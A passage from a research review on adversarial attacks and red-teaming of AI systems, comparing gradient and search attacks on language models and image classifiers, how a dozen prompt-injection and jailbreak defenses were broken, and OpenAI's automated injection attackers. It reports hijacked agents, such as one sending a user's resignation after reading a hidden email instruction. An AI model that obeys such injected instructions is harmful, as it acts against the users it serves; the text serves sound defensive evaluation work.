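| TAP, single task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
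| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| GCG, single task | 23.0% | below 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | below 1% |

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still succeed on many tasks when repeated. Over four independent runs, universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs with GPT-5.

To study transfer more closely, Hofer and colleagues selected task pairs on which GCG had worked against Qwen3-4B. The resulting injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for universal injections. All the injections were optimized on one small model, and the researchers note that optimizing on several models together might improve transfer.

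Another experiment suggests that the gradient wasn't helping much even on Qwen3-4B. The researchers replaced GCG's gradient-based suggestions with random tokens and left the rest of the method unchanged. On two of the four groups of tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard one about 25%. Removing gradients didn't hurt, so GCG's weakness can't be explained simply by its use of them. TAP's advantage probably comes from searching among meaningful sentences instead of strings of tokens.

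The result also depends on which model writes the sentences. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, universal TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's rate. Single-task TAP fell only to 36.6%, still well above GCG.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They drew on four kinds of attack:

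- Gradient attacks, for which they used GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model to write better attacks. This also uses gradients, but they update the attacker's own model and don't pass through the target.
- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts.
- A competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

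The table shows the main automated results. Except for MetaSecAlign, the search results for prompt injection come from agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 3.3.

| Defense | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Search | 95–99% |
| Optimized instructions (RPO) | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ) | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
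| Training (MetaSecAlign) | Search | 96% |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor) | Search | 90–94% |
| Filter (PIGuard) | Search | 71% |
| Hidden second run (MELON) | Search | 95% |

Against the remaining defense, Data Sentinel, the target performed the attacker's task instead of the user's with an accuracy above 80%. Results also varied with the target model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defense.

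Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend working directly with text. Hofer and colleagues say the study found gradients to be the least effective method. But Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient attack GCG against only one of the 12 defenses, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, two percentage points below reinforcement learning. They therefore base their judgment largely on general experience with such attacks, which they describe as slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune.

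People did best as a group. In 29 scenarios that both the search and the competition covered, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

### Why images and text give different answers

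An image attack usually combines thousands of tiny changes, and random guessing gets too few of their signs right. But a text attack makes a few large changes, whose effects are harder to predict from a gradient. Nasr and colleagues point out that a slight change of wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 allows about 3 million single-token swaps. Much of GCG's work is already search, because it tests its suggested swaps on the real model.

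Attackers also have more freedom with text than with images. An image attacker typically has to keep changes too faint to notice, which rules out influencing the model with visible words. *AdversariaLLM* notes that realistic attackers of language models can usually write almost anything. A language model that writes attacks can use this freedom to disguise a malicious instruction as a normal part of the user's task, and a token-by-token gradient search is unlikely to find such a disguise.

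Whether gradients help depends more on the type of input than on whether the target is a language model. WebInject attacked language models that read screenshots, and faint pixel changes worked far better on them than pop-ups with fixed written instructions. Learned surrogates for rendering, compression and camera processing are all used to attack images, where gradients have a better record than search without them. However, few studies compare the two directly in such pipelines, and the margin can be small. On one of two detectors, gradients through DTA's learned car renderer barely beat a genetic algorithm.

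### What counts as an equal budget?

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each attack gets its own budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues that a black-box jailbreak can look more efficient simply because it had more access to the target. Hofer and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. Their GCG runs tested about 200,000 candidate strings, while TAP's settings allowed about 100, but GPT-5 wrote each of TAP's. TAP took about 0.6 hours per single-task run and GCG 1.5 hours on one graphics processor. These times are a poor measure of the computing that GPT-5 required on OpenAI's servers.

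In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, including those run by any attacker model and by the judge that scores the answers. They compared GCG with PAIR, a simpler forerunner of TAP, and with ready-made jailbreak templates. To reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per prompt, PAIR 39 trillion and the templates 23 trillion. On the half-billion-parameter version, the figures were 20, 16 and 8 trillion. The gap between GCG and PAIR widens with model size because each GCG step runs the target on 128 candidates, while each PAIR step runs it once.

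Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after 10 steps, whereas GCG's original design uses 500, so these figures don't show which method would work better if the attacks ran much longer. None of the three attacks was tailored to a particular defense, either.

The comparison changes if only queries to the target are counted, because an attacker who runs GCG on a local copy sends none until the final attempt. The operator therefore has little to notice or block. The drawback is that the strings transfer poorly. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, where success leveled off at 15% even when they used all 10 steps.

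*AdversariaLLM* also separates the resources used to find an attack from those used to sample the target's answers repeatedly. Some attacks barely optimize the prompt but send it, or variations of it, many times, while GCG optimizes the prompt heavily and sends it few times. A single total can therefore hide which kind of attack an attacker has the resources to run.

### Newer attacks of both kinds

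Gradient attacks on text have improved since the studies that ranked them last. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents, including Claude Code, repeatedly rewrote attack algorithms and tested them with a fixed amount of compute. The agents started with more than 30 published methods that attack a model by optimizing a string of tokens.

The best new algorithm succeeded 80% of the time against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, while the best existing one succeeded 47.5% of the time. The best new algorithms reached 100% on the largest MetaSecAlign model, where the strongest older method reached 82% even after automated tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models, for the unrelated goal of forcing a model to output random tokens.

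Claude's best algorithm on the random-token task sends gradients through a stand-in for the choice of token. It builds on a method that starts with soft mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows them to single tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reached a loss of 0.12, compared with 1.70 for the best tuned older method. Soft mixtures had done far worse than GCG in Zou and colleagues' jailbreak tests, but this result suggests the optimizer may have been the reason. A variant that used the straight-through estimator only reached a loss of 11.9, though Claude tried just one version of it.

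*Claudini* produced its new algorithms mostly by recombining and tuning existing ideas, which suggests that earlier comparisons underestimated how well gradients work on text. But it didn't compare these algorithms with a language model that writes fluent attacks. Its MetaSecAlign test only required the model to output a single word, which is easier than triggering the actions in AgentDojo, where Nasr and colleagues' search reached a 96% success rate against the same defense. The new algorithms also need the target's weights.

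Methods that don't need the weights have also advanced. *Learning to Inject* (2026) used reinforcement learning in AgentDojo, with 260 evaluations for each pair of tasks. Hofer and colleagues report that it achieved high success rates on several frontier models.

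## Does a non-differentiable step protect a system?

A non-differentiable step can stop an attacker who relies on exact gradients, but the adversarial examples usually still exist, and other methods can find them. Researchers have repeatedly broken defenses built on such steps, sometimes cutting accuracy from a claimed 50% or more to zero. The steps can still make attacks take more work. A few also discard information that an attack needs, which protects the system more durably.

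### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image-classifier defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which had several causes: a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step made the gradient missing or wrong, a random step made it vary between runs, or a very long computation made it vanish or grow out of control. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within each defense's own limit on how much an image could change.

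One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. Its creators reported 50% accuracy on small photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by about 8 levels out of 255. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, replacing each digit with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to zero.

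The encoding's creators also combined it with adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, whereas a model adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had made the model weaker, probably because the attack used in training couldn't find the worst examples. In the original results, adversarial examples made for another model had already cut accuracy to 67%, which suggests that the white-box attack wasn't working properly, since it should have cut accuracy at least as much.

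Another defense offered five ways to transform a picture before classifying it: cropping and rescaling, using fewer bits per pixel, JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild the picture from remaining pixels or from patches of clean images. The best kept accuracy above 60%. The defense's designers thought it especially important that attackers didn't know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over those choices and used BPDA for the non-differentiable parts. This reduced accuracy under the strongest transformation to zero, and every attack produced the wrong label they had chosen.

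Defense-GAN, the partly broken defense, uses an image generator to redraw a handwritten digit before classifying it. The attack on it worked 45% of the time. Some of the generator's own images were adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defense would pass on unchanged. The real version found the closest match only approximately, which blocked some of the attacks.

The two defenses that didn't obscure their gradients were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the claimed robustness of either one.

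### Thirteen later defenses

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with tests against adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all 13 defenses they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). (Attacks on the 12 language-model defenses discussed earlier had similar results.) Many of the 13 didn't depend on a non-differentiable step, but three show what such a step can and can't do.

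The k-Winners-Take-All defense deliberately makes gradients useless. In each layer, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau is a poor guide to the loss on the next. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step of the attack, which revealed the overall trend in the loss, just as averaging did for rounding.

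Another defense ended with a calculation that took the exponential of a number and then its logarithm. Mathematically, this returns the original number, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. With these two operations removed, the attack succeeded, so their only effect had been to interfere with it.

ME-Net drops random pixels from an image and fills them in with a non-differentiable method. The original evaluation had already tested BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in for this step. Tramèr and colleagues found that the identity was a poor approximation, because the method often failed to restore the missing pixels, but that it was still good enough for the attack. Averaging the approximate gradient over 40 random sets of missing pixels made the attack much stronger.

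The table compares accuracy under the original or simpler attack with accuracy under the adapted attack. The input transformations were tested on ImageNet photographs and the other defenses on a set of small photographs, so the rows can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Defense | Original or simpler attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
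| Best input transformation | over 60% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

ME-Net's remaining 15% accuracy may come from the classifier rather than the non-differentiable step. When the researchers removed that step and attacked the classifier directly, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged and repaired pictures seems to have made the classifier somewhat harder to fool.

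### Signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason

A low attack success rate can mean that a system is robust or that the attack is faulty. Besides the sign mentioned earlier, a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack, Athalye and colleagues list several results that point to a faulty attack:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
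- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase success.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes.

The last sign is the easiest to interpret. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to half the full brightness range can turn any picture into plain gray, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

Carlini and colleagues add a check for non-differentiable steps. The evaluator puts the same step in front of an ordinary model with no other defense and attacks that model. If this attack also fails, the attack may be handling the step incorrectly. They warn that a defense can pass all of their checks and still be ineffective, and that some of the strongest defenses fail at least one.

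Testing a defense with adversarial examples made on a substitute model isn't enough to show that it works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less under attack. The k-Winners-Take-All paper relied on this test, which it called the strongest black-box attack, and didn't try attacks that query the defended model directly.

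### Making the step harder to imitate

If BPDA works because a defense returns something close to its input, a defender could choose a step that doesn't. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) sets out four requirements for such a step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$. The step should be random and non-differentiable, and it should turn a normal picture $x$ into a quite different picture that keeps the same label, so that $f(g(x)) = f(x)$.

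A step can meet the first two requirements because labels depend on a picture's content more than on its exact pixels. Slightly shifting parts of a dog in a picture changes many pixel values but not the label. The identity then passes the gradient back to the wrong places. Qiu and colleagues built two defenses on this principle, each combining a form of compression with random distortion or resizing. They report that even 10,000 rounds of BPDA with averaging succeeded less than 7% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

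The result is reasonable evidence that the defense resists attacks that use the identity as a stand-in, which is how Qiu and colleagues describe BPDA. But BPDA in general allows any differentiable stand-in, and another might match better than the identity. ME-Net also shows that a poor match can be enough if the attacker averages over the randomness. An attack using a well-chosen mix of gradients also broke Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations, some of which are non-differentiable. That attack doesn't refute the 7% figure, which is for a different defense, but it shows that combining randomness with non-differentiable steps isn't reliably safe.

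### Hiding layers in secure hardware

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and prevent the attacker from reading part of it. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) is a defense of this kind for federated learning, in which many people's devices jointly train one model. Each device holds a copy, so a dishonest participant can compute adversarial examples on it and use them against everyone else.

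Pelta places the model's first layers in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the device's owner can't read. The enclaves it targets may hold only 30 megabytes, while large image models often exceed 500, so most of the model stays exposed. The attacker can still compute the gradient as far back as the protected layers, but not all the way to the image, because the chain-rule factors for those layers are hidden in the enclave.

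Queyrut and colleagues report strong protection against an attack designed for this type of model, but acknowledge that an attacker could train a stand-in for the hidden layers and use BPDA. They argue that the attacker knows nothing about those layers' weights and has limited time before the next version replaces the current model. Training a stand-in also gets harder as the enclave hides more layers.

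Pelta hides layers without changing the model's answers, so the same adversarial examples still exist. Hiding the layers delays attackers, which could be valuable if the model changes often, although an example computed on one version may also work on the next.

### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Each step is differentiable, but exact gradients take a lot of memory because there are many steps, and they vary between runs because the process is random.

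*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a prominent version of this defense. It reported about 71% accuracy on small photographs under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. The attack computed gradients with a memory-saving method meant to follow the full cleaning process. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested the same defense with PGD, averaging gradients over several random runs and computing them through a shortened version of the cleaning process. Accuracy fell to about 47%. The shortened process is a hand-made surrogate, and it gave a stronger attack than the memory-saving method.

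*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) argues that errors in computing gradients had inflated earlier robustness figures. It also argues against judging an attack on a single random cleaning, since an attacker may be able to submit the same picture again. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies restored some robustness, but a different kind of attack defeated that version too. Much of the apparent protection therefore depended on the quality of the attacker's gradients and the number of attempts allowed.

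### A classifier that only looks things up

Two studies from 2026 tested surrogate attacks on systems that give the attacker no gradient. One concerns weightless neural networks, small classifiers that can run on cheap hardware. They convert an input into bits with a thermometer encoding, group the bits, and look up each group in memory tables filled during training. The network predicts the class whose tables contain the most groups.

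Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary neural network to imitate such a classifier on handwritten digits. Attacks fooled this substitute on 89% to 95% of images. The table shows the share of those successful attacks that also fooled the real classifier, for two attack methods. The last column gives results for a search that used the real classifier's scores instead of gradients.

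| On-off digits per pixel | Substitute, PGD | Substitute, momentum attack | Search with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 15.0% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 17.1% | 25.5% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 30.8% | 39.7% | 95.0% |

The search fooled the one-digit version most of the time, though someone who tried only the substitute might conclude that this version was nearly safe. However, the substitute attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the search had a limit on the total change and could concentrate it on a few pixels. About 81% of the pixels were completely black, and with four or fewer digits per pixel, a change of 0.15 can't move a black pixel past even the lowest threshold. The search moved individual pixels just across a threshold. Its advantage therefore reflects its ability to concentrate changes as well as its access to the real scores.

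The attack also used the substitute on both the forward and backward passes, so the substitute's errors went uncorrected. The results don't show how well BPDA would work.

Discrete steps can even make a system more fragile. A related classifier, BTHOWeN, places its thresholds close together around each pixel's typical value. Random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel cut its accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%. With evenly spaced thresholds, its accuracy under the same noise was 94.3%.

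Coutinho and colleagues also tested weightless networks that detect attacks in network traffic. An attack through a substitute model lowered the standard version's accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, but random changes within the same limit lowered it by 24, so most of the damage required no gradient. The test didn't require the altered measurements to correspond to traffic that could exist, so it provides little evidence about whether a real intruder could evade detection.

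### Forging a brain signal

The other study, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026), attacked systems that identify people by their brain activity, recorded through electrodes on the scalp. The system computes how the signals from different electrodes vary together, compares the result with a stored profile, and accepts or rejects the person. Tapal and Bagley explain that the calculations in these systems are differentiable in principle, but the attacker has no access to them.

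The attacker has a recording of someone's brain activity and alters it to pass as another person. In one attack, the attacker trains a network to imitate the system's match score and uses the network's gradients to design the alterations. In another, the attacker chooses among eight simple kinds of alteration, such as adding noise, and learns from the system's decisions which kinds work. The table shows how often the main system accepted the wrong person, as a range across datasets.

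| Activity during recording | Unaltered recording | Search over eight alterations | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching rapidly flashed images | 10–11% | 14–16% | 0–2% |
| Resting | 81–90% | 76–86% | 80–88% |
| Imagining hand movements | 0–7% | 0–5% | 1–11% |

The surrogate attack did no better than an unaltered recording on six of the eight sets of recordings. For resting recordings, this was because the system already accepted most impostors without any attack, since different people's resting activity looked too similar. People's profiles were much easier to tell apart with imagined hand movements, and this seems to have protected the system better than the missing gradient did.

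The ranking changed when Tapal and Bagley replaced the matching rule with one that learns a boundary between people. Surrogate gradients then succeeded about 20% of the time, and the search about 1%, on recordings made while people watched flashed images. But a third attack, which trained a generator from the system's decisions without any surrogate, reached 19%. The advantage therefore seems to come from the flexible generator, and the surrogate's gradients seem to add little. The successful alterations were large, at 32% to 48% of the original signal's strength.

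### Discarding information, limiting access and adding randomness

A non-differentiable step can make some attacks impossible if it discards information, but hiding the gradient alone does not change the system's outputs. If two inputs are identical after the step, the rest of the system cannot distinguish them, whatever method the attacker uses. For example, a thermometer encoding with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 produces the same digits for every value between 0.43 and 0.57, so changing a pixel of value 0.5 by 0.07 has no effect.

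Coutinho and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for the standard weightless network. They count the number of lookups, $q$, that an allowed change could affect. Each affected lookup can take a point from the winning class and give one to a rival, so the answer can't change if the winner leads by more than $2q$. For example, if 5 of a class's 50 lookups could change, a lead of 11 points guarantees the same answer.

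The step protects the system only to the extent that it discards detail. Using one digit per pixel instead of six cut the search's success rate from 95% to 62% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black and white, so they lose little from the reduced precision. A task that depends on subtle shades would probably lose more.

Query limits, by contrast, restrict what an attacker can learn. The search against the weightless network used up to 5,000 attempts per image and needed the classifier's scores. An operator could allow fewer attempts or return only the final label. Carlini and colleagues note that label-only attacks need many more queries, although designers are less likely to block them by accident. A query limit does little against adversarial examples computed on a substitute model, and none of these measures would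 protect the resting-state system, where the first attempt usually works.

Secrecy can be legitimate, as it is for cryptographic keys. Carlini and colleagues say that a secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker shouldn't be able to work it out by querying the system. A fixed but undisclosed processing step often fails the second test because an attacker can train a surrogate on its inputs and outputs, as Phan and colleagues did with proprietary camera chips.

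Fresh random choices meet both conditions, but they often add less protection than they appear to, because an attacker can average over them to find attacks that work for most of them. Randomness can also cause errors on its own. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same unaltered picture to one defense, it misclassified the picture 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it just by resubmitting the picture.

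### When a higher cost is worth having

Athalye and colleagues argue that a system is no more robust if extra computation means adversarial examples take ten seconds to find instead of one. This is the right standard for testing whether adversarial examples exist. The delay may still help an operator, because real attackers have limited time and money and can choose an easier target.

Slow processing discouraged Tramèr and colleagues from developing further attacks on one version of ME-Net, but it didn't protect that version. Processing took about a second per picture, so averaging over 40 random runs at each of 200 steps would take over two hours per picture on a single processor. They instead reused their best attack from the faster version, and the slow version's accuracy fell to 13%.

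The defender must also run the extra processing on every picture, while the attacker has extra work only for the pictures under attack. A delay helps most against attacks that an attacker must compute separately for each target, such as a change fitted to one web page and one request. It helps less when the attacker can reuse the result many times, as with a paint pattern for cars.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the attack

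Randomized smoothing uses randomness to prove that no small change can alter an answer. The system adds fresh random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label appears with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

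$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. For example, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 97.7\%$, $R$ is about 0.5. The proof uses only how often each label appears, so it applies to any classifier, differentiable or not. It holds even if the attacker knows everything except the noise.

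The guarantee covers only small changes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical color image, a total change of 0.5 is about a third of one brightness level per value, while many attacks in this report could change each value by 8 or 16 levels. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs against changes totaling 0.5, using 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) raised the share to 71% by cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model before classifying them. The cleaning resembles diffusion purification, but here the vote over noisy copies supports a proof, so a better attack can't lower the certified share.

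Such proofs also apply to one input at a time. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof that nobody can fool a classifier by slightly changing one set of pictures doesn't cover the next picture it receives. They wrote in 2019 that the best defenses without proofs often seemed to withstand far larger changes.

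## What does this mean for red-teaming deployed AI systems?

Red-teamers can use a surrogate model to find an attack, but they have to run the attack on the real system to learn whether it works. Testing a product's model without the rest of the system can make the product look more or less dangerous than it is. Developers are in the best position to test the full system, and OpenAI has trained AI attackers that practice on simulated agents. However, developers' published reports often leave out details that outsiders need to judge the results.

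### Errors in both directions

A step in the pipeline can weaken or stop an attack that works on the model alone. JPEG compression greatly weakened Seip and Hein's altered product pictures, so a test without it would overstate the danger to a shop that compresses its pictures. Restoring the real tokenizer completely stopped one attack by Rando and colleagues.

Testers can also run an attack that ignores a processing step, see it fail, and conclude that the system is safe. Shin and Song's ordinary attack almost never worked after heavy JPEG compression, while the one that modeled the compression usually did. In the WebInject tests, the attack that ignored the monitor's color conversion never worked.

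Tests of text attacks can go wrong in a similar way. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), researchers test most defenses against prompt injection with a fixed set of handwritten attacks. Five defenses kept the success rate of such attacks near zero on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. *AutoDojo* then used a language model to adapt the injections with a small query budget, and the attacks succeeded against every defense except Progent. The low success rates therefore mostly reflected weak attacks, except perhaps in Progent's case.

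Testers also need access to the version that people use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

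### What a test report should include

The experiments described so far suggest that a report on a full-pipeline test should state:

- which steps the attack ran for real, which it imitated and which it ignored, on both the forward and backward passes;
- how closely each stand-in matched the real step, and how far the success rate fell when the real step replaced it;
- how often the attack reached its final goal on the real pipeline, such as getting an agent to send an email;
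- how many attempts and how much computing the attack used;
- how often unaltered inputs, random changes and a search without gradients reached the same goal;
- how well the system still did its normal work.

A close match between the surrogate's outputs and the target's isn't enough by itself, as ComModel's imitation of Facebook showed. It also matters whether the attack achieves its final goal, because an attack can fail after the model answers, as many did in Liu and colleagues' tests of computer-using agents.

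The measured success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested language models in 21 scenarios with an AI attacker that could change its approach after each response. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first message and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Some of this increase may have come from extra chances rather than from adapting, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time.

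A test in which every attack fails can also leave a lot of uncertainty. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 26% after 10 attempts and 3% after 100. The formula applies only to more attempts of the same kind, so it gives no limit on how well a better attack would do.

Similar averages can hide different weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but very different weaknesses. A large collection of successful attacks may also contain one attack repeated many times, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*. OpenAI noted in earlier work that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that don't work. Using several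 attackers can increase variety. The three in *Adaptive Adversaries* together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

Developers differ in how much of this they publish. Of three model reports VentureBeat compared, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most detailed figures. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt injection benchmarks, but didn't break down success rates by type of agent or show how they rose with repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3's improvement over earlier models without giving absolute rates.

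### An attacker that practices in a simulator

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tests Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections, using reinforcement learning so that it would learn from its successes and failures. Each attack goes through several drafts:

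1. The attacker writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection.
3. The attacker receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, until it settles on a final version.

This process doesn't need a gradient through the agent or its tools. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the attacker's goals, such as getting the agent to send an email or make a bank transaction, are "long-horizon" and "non-continuous". Success may come only after many steps, with no smooth measure of progress. The same properties make tool calls hard to imitate with a differentiable surrogate. OpenAI also says that the attacker improves as the underlying language models do, and that the method can use more computing power.

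*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) rejects gradients through the target for similar reasons. The target generates discrete tokens, its pipeline may contain non-differentiable steps, and the attacker would need the target's weights to compute the gradients.

Like a learned surrogate, OpenAI's simulator lets the attacker try attacks without running each one on the real system, but it returns a written record instead of a gradient. The record could show partial progress, such as the agent considering an injected instruction before deciding against it, which gives the attacker more information than a plain failure would. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

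OpenAI reports that the attacker led agents through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that hadn't appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one example, an email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

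The post doesn't report success rates from before or after this update, or how closely the simulator matched the real agent. According to Tech Digest, a spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful injections. The post is good evidence that the method finds attacks people had missed, but it doesn't show how well the fix worked.

### From the simulator to a real vending machine

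In *GPT‑Red* (July 2026), OpenAI trained a stronger attacker, also called GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defender models. The attacker was rewarded for causing failures, and the defenders for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. On a copy of an existing set of prompt injection challenges, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or how much time each side had, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in effort.

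Another test checked whether attacks developed in a simulator also worked on a real AI agent, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practiced on a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order. Many of the surrogate studies also made this kind of final check. But the test involved only one agent, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the same attacks worked in the simulator, so readers can't tell how much, if at all, the success rate fell on the real agent.

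OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of the GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI calls direct prompt injections. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. For several benchmarks of indirect injections, which target developer tools and browsing, OpenAI reports only that the model resisted more than 97% of attacks.

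The test behind the 0.05% figure also favored the defender, because OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before it trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better, and OpenAI says that its continued training of attackers has revealed new threats to existing models. OpenAI also checked for a common problem, in which a model resists attacks only because it has become less capable or refuses more requests, and found no loss of normal abilities.

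Training on attacks doesn't always help. Zorz reports on research in which training agents on more prompt injections made them easier to hijack. A lack of variety in the attacks might explain the difference from OpenAI's results, although differences in the models and training could matter just as much.

### Who needs a surrogate?

A learned surrogate for one step is most useful to testers who can compute gradients through the rest of the pipeline. Developers can do this with their own models, and so can companies that build products on open-weight models. These testers often have the source code for the other steps too, so they may be able to write a differentiable version by hand. They are more likely to need a learned surrogate for equipment and services that belong to someone else, such as a user's monitor, a phone's camera chip or a social network's image processing. For text attacks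 on agents, they can search in a simulator without using gradients, as OpenAI does.

Testers who work with a developer get whatever access their agreement provides. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. A tester may be able to attack the whole product without seeing the model's weights or reasoning. Time can also be limited. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, or only about 12 hours each if the totals are close to those minimums.

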